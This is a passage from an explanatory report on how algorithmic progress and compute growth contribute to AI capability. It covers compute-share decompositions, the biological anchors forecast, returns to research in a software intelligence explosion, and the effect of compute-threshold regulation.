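Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, give compute much more of the credit. They attribute 80–90% of the performance of the best models to it. They used 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. With y for a model's score after a correction for lucky guesses, they fitted:

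- ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.789 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The left side is the log-odds of the score, which rises steadily with the logarithm of compute even though the score can't exceed 100%. The period effect measures improvements shared by the whole field. The developer effect, or "secret sauce", measures how much better one company's models score than other models from the same period with the same compute. The remainder is specific to the individual model.

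Dividing an effect by the slope of 0.789 converts it into compute. The shared improvement between the first period, which ended in September 2023, and the last, which began in July 2024, was 0.692:

- shared gain = 10^(0.692/0.789) ≈ 7.5

The study then breaks down the sources of two changes. The first is the rise in the top score in the data, from Meta's Llama 2 70B to OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The second is the drop in size of the smallest model from a major developer that scores at least 15%, from Google's Flan-UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B.

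| Contribution to the log-odds | Top score, 30.2% to 84.6% | Smallest model, 16.6% to 18.0% |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer's own methods | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

Compute grew nearly 5,000-fold between the two top models, and this growth alone would have raised the record score by more than it actually rose. At the 15% level, better methods let small models match older large ones with one-fiftieth of the compute. Shared progress and the developer's own methods contributed about equally to offsetting that reduction.

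#### Why its split differs

By the formula for shares, a 7.5-fold software gain alongside a 5,000-fold increase in compute is only 19% of the total, less than half of the 41% calculated above. The share is smaller because compute grew faster, not because software improved more slowly. The midpoints of the first and last periods are about 1.6 years apart, so a 7.5-fold gain is about 3.5× a year, close to the 3× that Epoch AI quotes. If compute had grown at 5× a year, it would have increased only 13-fold in 1.6 years, and software's share would have been 44%.

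The 5,000-fold increase results from the choice of the two top models. Llama 2 had the highest score in the data for the first period, but OpenAI had already released GPT-4, a much stronger model. For the later top model, GPT-4.5, Mertens and colleagues use a figure of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. They had to rely on estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai for closed models like this one. Epoch AI lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, an eighth of the GPT-4.5 figure.

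The formula predicts a better score than GPT-4.5 achieved. The −1.3 in the table means that GPT-4.5 did worse for its compute than Llama 2, by an amount equivalent to a 44-fold reduction in compute. Mertens and colleagues interpret this as a less efficient model, but an overestimate of GPT-4.5's compute would produce the same result.

They acknowledge that the estimates are very uncertain. When they repeated the analysis without any model that depended on LifeArchitect.ai, compute was still the main source of progress at the frontier. This result supports their ranking of the causes, but software's share over a typical period is probably higher than 19%.

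The 7.5-fold gain is uncertain too. The standard error of the slope is 0.192, so its 95% range is roughly 0.41 to 1.17. With the period effect unchanged, the gain would be 47× at the low end of that range and 4× at the high end. The same calculation gives a shared gain of about 51× for the 61 larger models from major developers and 1.7× for the 61 smaller ones. New methods may save more at large scale, but the estimate for the smaller models is too imprecise to tell.

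Differences between companies were as large as several years of shared progress. Microsoft's models used compute about 61 times as efficiently as those of small developers, while those of the Chinese company DeepSeek used it 2.3 times as efficiently. Within the same company, models at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th, after allowing for compute and date.

These advantages include high-quality datasets and "teacher" models, which most other studies count as software progress. Scher fits a trend through the most efficient models, so an efficient company's arrival counts as progress over time. Mertens and colleagues credit it to the company instead, which would make their shared gain smaller than Scher's even if both studies used the same models.

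The study excludes ten reasoning models, such as o1, because the compute they use while answering was unknown. When these were added, progress at the frontier appeared to depend less on compute. Reasoning training accounts for much of the progress since 2024, so the study is a better guide to the period before then.

### Why the two gains are hard to separate

All these splits assume that hardware and software contribute independently. In the satisfiability experiment, however, new solvers helped twice as much on the new computer as on the old one. Hardware and software interact similarly in AI training.

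Lu divides the efficiency of an AI system into four factors: the chip, the number format, the model's design, and the software that keeps the chips busy. The factors multiply, but Lu cautions that they strongly affect each other. For example, many chips can do twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, but the shorter numbers are less precise. To get this speedup in training, a developer needs both a chip that supports the format and a training method that tolerates the rounding errors.

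Epoch AI's measure of computation per dollar multiplies each operation by its number of bits, so it excludes the doubling in operations that comes from halving the bits, while a count of raw operations includes it. Both rules are valid, but an analyst who takes the hardware rate from one study and the software rate from another may count the doubling twice or leave it out.

Other methods save much more on large training runs than on small ones. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that the Transformer's advantage over an LSTM was about 77× at 2017 levels of compute and several hundredfold by 2023. The share calculation credits all of the later gain to software, even though most of it would not have appeared if compute budgets had stopped growing in 2017. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that growth in compute, rather than the discovery of new methods, may explain most of the measured algorithmic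 progress.

More computing power also helps researchers find better methods, because they can run more experiments. Part of the software gain is therefore a delayed result of the hardware gain, even when the new method would work well on an old machine.

### Why the two rates are often similar

Grace's evidence suggested that algorithmic gains had been between half as large as hardware gains and equally large. The economist Robin Hanson discussed the evidence before publication and asked why two such different activities should progress at similar rates. Huge companies make chips with enormous investment and close coordination, while many small groups of researchers develop algorithms, mostly for their own problems.

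Hanson considered several explanations:

- Both are digital technologies, so formal reasoning helps people improve them. But many other digital technologies have improved much more slowly.
- Both depend on software tools. People who describe progress in either field rarely give the tools much of the credit, though.
- Better algorithms make better chips possible. Engineers do need software to lay out and check circuits, but Hanson knew of little evidence that this set the pace.
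- Better chips make better algorithms possible. Researchers may have plenty of ideas but lack the computing power to try them, or may know of methods that are worth using only on larger inputs.

Hanson preferred the last explanation and proposed a test. Single processors had started to improve more slowly, while machines with many processors had not. If hardware gains determine how fast algorithms improve, progress on algorithms that run one step at a time should also slow, while parallel algorithms should keep improving.

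The evidence for Hanson's explanation is mixed. Tontici found that more problems have gained from new parallel algorithms than from new sequential ones since the 1980s, as Hanson's explanation predicts. But progress on the textbook problems had already slowed after the 1970s, while single processors were still improving quickly (SPECint scores grew by about 26% a year in the 1990s). The slowdown is better explained by many of those problems having reached their lower bounds.

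The NanoGPT speedrun is another partial test. Entrants made their 30-fold gain without changing chips, so better methods don't always need a bigger machine. But each run is short and cheap, and entrants can run as many experiments as they can afford. A proper test would limit the total computing power available for all their experiments.

The AI-written algorithms of 2026 may tie algorithmic progress more closely to hardware, because the models that found them took vast amounts of compute to train. Few of the new algorithms save much in practice yet.

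There may also be less to explain than Hanson thought, because the similarity between software and hardware rates probably depends largely on which fields are compared. The rates were similar in several fields with good records. Measured in doublings, software gained 73% as much as hardware in Koch and colleagues' linear programming tests, 131% as much in mixed-integer programming, and 167% as much in Hippke's test of Stockfish. But in the broader survey of textbook problems, many families hardly improved and others improved far faster than hardware.

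The evidence is too weak to support Hanson's conclusion that governments should fund hardware research rather than algorithm research, because better algorithms would follow anyway.

### Where gains come from as chips slow down

In *There's plenty of room at the Top*, Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020) argue that transistors can't get much smaller, so computing will have to improve in other ways. They expect the gains to come from better-written software, better algorithms and simpler or more specialised chips.

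Their best-known example is multiplying two matrices with a four-line program in Python, an easy but slow programming language. Mytton reports in *Paper notes* that rewriting it in C made it 47 times faster. Dividing the work among processor cores and using the chip's special instructions brought the total speedup to 62,806-fold, about 1,300 times faster than the plain C version.

This speedup would not appear in a survey of time complexity, because the number of multiplications did not change, or in a Moore's-law rate, because the chip was the same. Yet it equals almost 16 doublings, or 32 years of Moore's law. Few programs could gain that much, since programmers who care about speed don't write heavy numerical code in plain Python.

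Rapid hardware progress helped to create this waste. According to a *Science* paper from MIT's CSAIL laboratory, programmers could write code that was easy to produce rather than fast, because new chips made up for the difference. They often adapt general software to a specific task instead of writing something new. If each layer of adapted software is 80% as efficient as custom code, 20 layers run at 0.8²⁰, or about a ninetieth, of the custom code's speed.

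Leiserson and colleagues cite the maximum-flow problem, which asks how much can pass through a network of pipes or roads with limited capacities, as an example of algorithmic progress. Since the late 1970s, better algorithms have reduced the time needed to solve it by nearly as much as better hardware has. They expect the largest future gains in newer areas such as machine learning, where researchers have had less time to find the easy improvements.

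Specialised chips can run some applications tens to hundreds of times faster. AI chips are the obvious example, and they help explain why computation per dollar has grown so much faster than SPECint. But specialised chips speed up only the programs that suit them, whereas smaller transistors used to speed up almost everything. Making code faster also takes skilled work, with no guarantee of how much it will save. MIT CSAIL says that companies such as Google and Amazon can profit from even a small improvement because they run the same software across huge data centres.

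## What the measured rates imply in forecasts of AI progress

Many forecasts of AI progress estimate when developers will be able to afford enough compute to train a model that can do a certain kind of work. Cheaper chips and bigger budgets bring that date closer, as do better algorithms, which reduce the compute the model needs. These gains compound, so an error in the yearly rate of algorithmic progress can shift the predicted date by a decade.

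### The biological anchors forecast

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy circulated a draft report known as "biological anchors". Cotra asked when a developer could afford to train a transformative model, one with effects at least as profound as the Industrial Revolution's. A 2022 summary by Epoch AI explains the calculation.

Cotra first estimated how much compute such a model would need with the methods of 2020, using comparisons with nature. A comparison with a human growing up gave about 10²⁸ FLOP, while a comparison with the whole of evolution gave about 10⁴¹. Cotra took a weighted mix of several such estimates, then worked out when that much compute would become affordable, with these assumptions:

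- the price of computation halves every 2.5 years
- after 2025, spending on the largest training run doubles every two years, up to 1% of the largest economy's GDP
- algorithmic efficiency doubles every two to three years

The median date was 2052.

Cotra's evidence for the third assumption pointed to faster progress. Scott Alexander quotes the reasoning in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). Hernandez and Brown had found a halving time of 16 months for image classifiers, and commercial mixed-integer programming solvers had one of about 13 months. Paul Christiano thought the six areas in Grace's report were consistent with halving times of 13 to 36 months.

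Cotra lengthened these times for two reasons. First, they came from narrow problems with clear benchmarks, which researchers could work on directly, whereas nobody could measure progress on a transformative model because nobody had trained one. Second, such a model might depend on advances in several partly separate areas, such as vision, language and movement. Cotra admitted to having done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and expected many readers to prefer other numbers.

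Alexander compares Cotra's assumptions with Epoch AI figures that John Crox compiled in 2025. Cotra's assumption about algorithmic progress amounts to about 30% a year, while the later figure is 200%, or 3×. Effective compute grows 3.6× a year under Cotra's assumptions and 10.7× a year in the later figures.

The effect on the date is easy to calculate. Alexander describes the distance from the models of 2020 to the target as about twelve orders of magnitude, or a factor of a trillion. If all rates stay constant:

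| Algorithmic progress | Growth in physical compute | Growth in effective compute | Years to grow a trillion-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3× (Cotra) | 2.8× | 3.6× | 22 |
| 1.7× (Hernandez and Brown) | 2.8× | 4.7× | 18 |
| 3× | 2.8× | 8.3× | 13 |
| 3× | 3.6× | 10.7× | 12 |

Correcting the algorithmic rate alone brings the date forward by about nine years, and also correcting the growth in compute adds only one more. Cotra's cautious adjustment accounts for about four of the nine years. The other five arise because Cotra relied on a study of image classifiers, which measured a rate well below later estimates for language models. Cotra's own median was later than this table suggests because it assumed that growth in spending and hardware would eventually slow.

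Anson Ho of Epoch AI also thinks this assumption alone may have made the forecast over a decade too late. When Crox put the newer figures into Tom Davidson's 2023 update of the model, the median moved from 2043 to 2030.

These corrections compare the forecast with newer inputs, not with the actual arrival of a transformative model. The 3× figure has a 95% interval of 1.5× to 64×. A better forecast in 2020 would have used a wide range for algorithmic progress, as Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research argued when he criticised the model for treating such rates as single fixed values. Cotra's forecast gave less than a 10% chance of a transformative model arriving by the dates that many forecasters now consider most likely.

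### Projections of effective compute

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a simpler forecast by counting orders of magnitude (factors of ten) in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first part of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He estimated that compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow by about half an order of magnitude, or 3.2×, a year, so together they multiply effective compute by about 10 each year. He separately counted gains from "unhobbling", such as turning a chatbot into an agent that can carry out tasks. He concluded that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, was "strikingly plausible" by 2027.

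*From AGI to ASI*, a 2026 paper by Google DeepMind researchers, also forecasts that effective compute will grow about 10× a year, which would multiply it by 10 billion over ten years. The paper also considers a case in which investment stops growing. Better chips and algorithms would still cut the cost of a fixed AI workload by about 4× a year, so a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten.

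Long projections magnify any error in the annual growth rate. The DeepMind researchers assume that hardware and investment together multiply effective compute by 3.75 each year. If software also improves at 2× a year, the low end of Ho's 80% interval, effective compute grows about 600 million-fold in ten years. At 50× a year, the high end, it grows by a factor of about 5 × 10²². The researchers acknowledge that the uncertainties compound and that effective compute doesn't translate directly into ability. If each equal step in ability takes ten times as much effective compute as the last, exponential growth in compute raises ability only at a constant rate.

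They attribute the efficiency gains mostly to many small improvements. In their training experiments, however, Gundlach and colleagues found that two changes that save more compute at larger scales explained most of the gain. A trend driven by many small improvements can continue as long as researchers keep finding them, but one driven by a few large changes may depend on another invention as important as the Transformer, or on training runs continuing to grow.

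### What happens if compute stops growing

If training compute stays fixed for three years while algorithms improve by 3× a year, effective compute rises 27-fold (3 × 3 × 3), provided the gains multiply compute at any scale. If the gains appear only in larger training runs, effective compute may hardly rise.

Tom Cunningham and colleagues give a formula for each case in an appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. C is an index of capability that plays the role of effective compute, A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute:

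- gains at any scale: C = A × T
- gains that need compute: C = min(A, T) × T

Here min(A, T) means the smaller of A and T. In the second formula, better algorithms help until A reaches T, after which they add nothing without more compute.

| Situation | A and T at the start | A and T after three years | Rise in C, first formula | Rise in C, second formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute frozen | 1 and 1 | 27 and 1 | 27× | 1× |
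| Compute frozen, with room for better algorithms | 1 and 10 | 27 and 10 | 27× | 10× |
| Compute grows 5× a year | 1 and 1 | 27 and 125 | 3,375× | 3,375× |

In the second row, capability rises for about two years and then stops. In the third row, compute grows faster than algorithms improve, and whenever that happens the two formulas give exactly the same results. Past results are therefore a poor guide to a freeze.

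Under the second formula, progress on algorithms during a freeze can still raise capability once compute grows. If compute in the first row later rose 27-fold, capability would rise 729-fold, because the developer could then use the algorithms from the three frozen years.

Cunningham and colleagues present the second formula as an extreme case, and the true gain probably lies between the results of the two formulas. Forethought calculated a doubling time of 13 months for small models at fixed compute, which implies a gain of 7× in three years, nearly all of it from the one-time switch to Transformers. The 1.6× a year found after that switch, in the speedrun and the comparison of yearly datasets and recipes, implies a gain of 4× over the same period. For small models, 4× to 7× is therefore a better guess than 27×, although none of these experiments included reasoning training.

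A freeze on compute could also change which methods researchers look for. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers may have found methods suited to large training runs because their runs were getting larger. With fixed compute, developers would have more reason to look for methods that improve small runs, as academic groups already do.

Forethought adds that the level at which compute is frozen may matter, because larger runs may make new kinds of improvement possible. A freeze at 10³² FLOP could therefore leave researchers with many more methods to discover than a freeze at 10²⁷ FLOP. These arguments are reasonable, but nobody has tested them yet.

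### Returns to research

The debate about whether AI could accelerate its own development also usually assumes a freeze in compute. AI systems that do AI research could improve the software, which would make them more productive researchers, and so on. If this acceleration sustained itself without any extra chips, it would be a software intelligence explosion. Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* that one is possible once AI can do all the research.

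The argument depends on the returns to research, r, which measure how much efficiency rises when cumulative research effort doubles:

- new efficiency = old efficiency × 2^r

Cumulative effort means all the research done so far, not the amount done each year. Doubling cumulative effort doubles software efficiency if r is 1 and quadruples it if r is 2.

The value 1 is a threshold because each doubling of cumulative effort takes twice as much work as the one before. If researchers have done 100 units of work, they need another 100 to double the total, and then 200 to double it again. But if AI does the research, the first doubling also makes the workforce 2^r times as productive:

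- time for the next doubling = time for the last one × 2 / 2^r

If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next four take this long:

| Returns r | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 17 | 24 | 34 | 48 |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 1.5 | 12 months | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 | 3 |

Progress speeds up if r is above 1, because productivity gains then outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. The calculation assumes that r stays constant, that doubling efficiency doubles the amount of research, and that nothing else limits the research.

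#### How the measured rate changes the answer

Researchers estimate r from past growth rates:

- r = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research effort

Cunningham and colleagues use a threefold yearly gain in efficiency and assume that research effort, including both staff and chips, also tripled each year. That gives ln 3 / ln 3 = 1, exactly at the threshold. With the same growth in effort, other measured rates give very different results:

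| Yearly gain in efficiency | Returns r |
|---|---|
| 1.6× | 0.4 |
| 3× | 1.0 |
| 6× | 1.6 |
| 10× | 2.1 |

In February 2026, Ho argued in Epoch AI's newsletter that earlier analyses had used too low a rate. Replacing 3× a year with Ho's best guess of 10× makes an explosion look much more likely. Ho expected the returns to rise several-fold, though by this formula they only double.

Ho also saw that the usual models could err in the other direction. They credit research effort with all the gains in efficiency, or divide the credit between research effort and the compute used for experiments. If a large part of the gains appeared only because training runs grew, these models overestimate what research can achieve with fixed compute. In the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the changes whose savings don't depend on scale improved efficiency only 2.6-fold in 11 years. Counting only those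 changes would put r below 0.1. That estimate is too low because it leaves out what the Transformer saves even in small runs, but it shows how much the result depends on scale.

After weighing both corrections, Ho considered an explosion less likely than before but still possible. Better data might get around the limit, for instance if AI systems could build better practice tasks for other AI systems. Ho still gave about a 15% chance to an extreme case in which software improves 100,000-fold within a year.

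Other estimates of r also fall on both sides of 1. Karthik Tadepalli compiled several in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, including figures from Ho and Parker Whitfill, from Davidson and Thomas Houlden, and from Erdil and colleagues:

| Field | Source | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Image classification | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
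| Image classification | Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Chess engines | Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |

Eth and Davidson give a range of 1 to 4. Only the language estimate and this range exclude values below 1, and neither corrects for gains that depend on the size of training runs.

#### Doing more tasks and doing them cheaply

Tadepalli argues that a single value of r obscures two requirements: AI has to become able to do a growing share of research tasks and do them with less and less compute. If AI needs less compute but can't do new tasks, research eventually has to wait for the humans who do the rest. If it can do more tasks but needs as much compute for each, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more work.

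For the first requirement, Tadepalli uses the length of the longest tasks that AI models complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take skilled people. The evaluator METR found that this length had doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth to software and estimates returns of 3.45, well above the threshold.

The second requirement is much closer to failing. Tadepalli combined four estimates of yearly efficiency growth into a continuous rate of 0.92 and divided it by 0.86 for growth in research staff, which gives returns of 1.07. Taken alone, three of the four estimates put the returns above 1, and the fourth puts them far below:

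| Evidence used | Growth rate per year | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| Falling cost of running models | 1.17 | 1.36 |
| Training compute for language models | 0.99 | 1.15 |
| Training compute for image classifiers | 0.92 | 1.07 |
| Only gains that are the same at every scale | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Tadepalli then drew 200,000 random combinations of the inputs from their uncertainty ranges. Both requirements held in 49% of them. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Learning the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the result, while learning all five other inputs would remove 24%.

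Tadepalli warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion. The staff figures mostly cover the years since 2022, while some of the efficiency figures go back to 2012. The model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments and assumes that humans always keep some of the tasks. Its most useful result is that the rate of efficiency growth affects the outcome more than any other input.

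#### Is AI research already accelerating itself?

Cunningham and colleagues looked for signs that a self-sustaining acceleration had begun. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which an increase in training compute by a factor of 2.7 adds about 6.5 points. They assumed that a gain in efficiency does the same. With r at 1, progress sustains itself if each extra point makes AI research at least 15% more productive:

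- required gain per point = 1 / (r × 6.5)

They took the actual gain from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive. The index had risen by 16 points since early 2025, when AI's effect on such work was unclear. That is a gain of 9% per point, since 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4. They concluded that the feedback was still too weak, although it seemed to be getting stronger.

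This conclusion also depends on the rate of algorithmic progress. If efficiency improved by 10× a year instead of 3×, r would be 2.1 and the required gain would fall to about 7%, below the 9% they calculated. The required gain drops below 9% at about 7× a year, well within the published range. But the 9% is probably too high, because Cunningham and colleagues consider the engineers' answers an overestimate and faster engineering speeds up only part of the research. So a measured rate of 10× a year would not by itself show that the acceleration has started.

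### Compute for experiments

Researchers need chips to test their ideas. In 2024, only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute went into the final training of released models, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. The rest went into experiments and other training. If AI systems produced ideas ten times as fast but had the same number of chips, many ideas would have to wait to be tested.

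In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used changes in the relative prices of labour and compute to estimate how easily an AI company can replace one with the other. Their estimates range from no substitution to easy substitution, depending partly on whether larger models need larger experiments. A vast number of AI researchers could make up for a shortage of chips if substitution is easy, but would add almost nothing if it is impossible.

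Eth and Davidson also considered this bottleneck, along with the months it takes to train a new model from scratch. They suggest that with better algorithms, experiments and training runs would need less compute, so both could keep getting faster. That would hold only if small experiments predict what happens in large models. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who worked on GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

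Choosing better experiments would also let researchers make more progress with a fixed supply of chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite Favaro and Clark (2026), who compared Anthropic's models with human researchers at making AI research decisions. Claude models released in 2025 beat the humans 50% of the time, and a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, beat them 64% of the time in April 2026.

This suggests that AI systems might waste fewer experiments than people do, but a win rate doesn't measure how much compute that would save. Choosing experiments better also doesn't remove the need for very large runs to test methods that show their value only at that scale.

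AI systems may also use up the easy improvements quickly. In July 2026, METR tested AI agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, which people had already optimised heavily. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found their first improvements cheaply but made little progress after spending a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors needed about $2,500 of labour for each 1% of speedup, and their returns declined much more slowly than the agents' did.

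Progress can also stall if AI improves only part of the process. Suppose that training has two stages that each use half of the compute, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient:

- compute still needed = 0.5 + 0.5/100 = 0.505

Total efficiency only doubles, and even perfecting that stage would add almost nothing more. Cunningham and colleagues expect such growth spurts, with fast gains where a computer can easily check the results and slower gains elsewhere.

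### What textbook problems and solvers can add

Cotra used solvers as evidence about AI, which was reasonable in 2020, when there were few measurements of AI itself. But the 13-month halving time, or 90% a year, was at the high end of what solver studies have found. Koch and colleagues later measured 22% a year for mixed-integer problems that both old and new solvers could finish. In Sherry and Thompson's survey, the median textbook problem improved by 15% a year with a million items. Someone who relied on those two studies would have chosen an even slower rate than Cotra did and forecast an even later date.

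Averages from other fields are a poor substitute for measurements of AI. Textbook problems have a fixed definition of a correct answer, and some have a proven limit on how fast any algorithm can be. Algorithms for many of these problems have stopped improving, but we can't infer from this when progress in AI will stop, because nobody knows such a limit for training a model to a given level of ability.

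Other fields show how a yearly average can hide uneven progress. Textbook algorithms improved in rare jumps, and solvers gained most on their hardest problems. A forecast that assumes a smooth 3× improvement each year may be right over a decade but badly wrong over any two years. Chess engines also have a long record of both research effort and results, which AI lacks. Their estimated returns to research of 0.83 give some reason to doubt that values above 1 are normal, but the estimate covers only chess.

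Better textbook algorithms could also speed up AI directly, since training consists largely of matrix multiplication. The new methods of 2026 have not yet shown this benefit in practice.

### Rules based on compute thresholds

Some proposed rules forbid training runs above a set amount of compute, on the assumption that dangerous models need more. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute explains how algorithmic progress weakens such a rule. Governments have to keep lowering the threshold, and eventually a dangerous training run may fit on a cluster too small for anyone to monitor.

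That could happen within a few years or take more than a decade. Barnett writes that a leading model may need 100,000 GPUs to train. If the compute needed keeps falling and the training time stays the same, one GPU would be enough after:

- 10.5 years at 3× a year
- 5 years at 10× a year
- 2.8 years at 60× a year

Better chips would shorten these times. But a single GPU might not have enough memory, and the calculation assumes that the savings continue down to very small training runs, which is wrong if most improvements save much less in small runs. Forethought therefore expects a hard cap on compute to last longer than the usual rates imply, and sees less need to restrict research. One proposed treaty would combine a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP with research restrictions, partly because of the estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by 3× a year.

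Scale-dependence has the opposite effect on plans that let compute grow while trying to slow algorithmic progress, because larger training runs would make good methods easier to notice. Even a badly built Transformer would now beat an LSTM by an obvious margin. Forethought's example of such a plan is *AI 2040*, in which training runs grow to 10³² FLOP by 2035 while algorithmic progress slows.

Forethought's case for compute caps is weaker where developers can distil stronger models. How quickly a compute threshold becomes outdated depends on the rate of catch-up progress, which Scher estimates at 20× a year. A forecast of a software intelligence explosion depends instead on the rate of progress at the frontier. One can therefore expect thresholds to become outdated quickly and still doubt that software alone would make the best models improve explosively.

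Governments could avoid predicting the rate by lowering the threshold each time someone reaches a dangerous capability with less compute. But they would then act only after such a model existed. Barnett points out that it may be impossible to prove to other countries that every copy of a trained model has been deleted, and that a few GPUs can run a model that took tens of thousands of GPUs to train.
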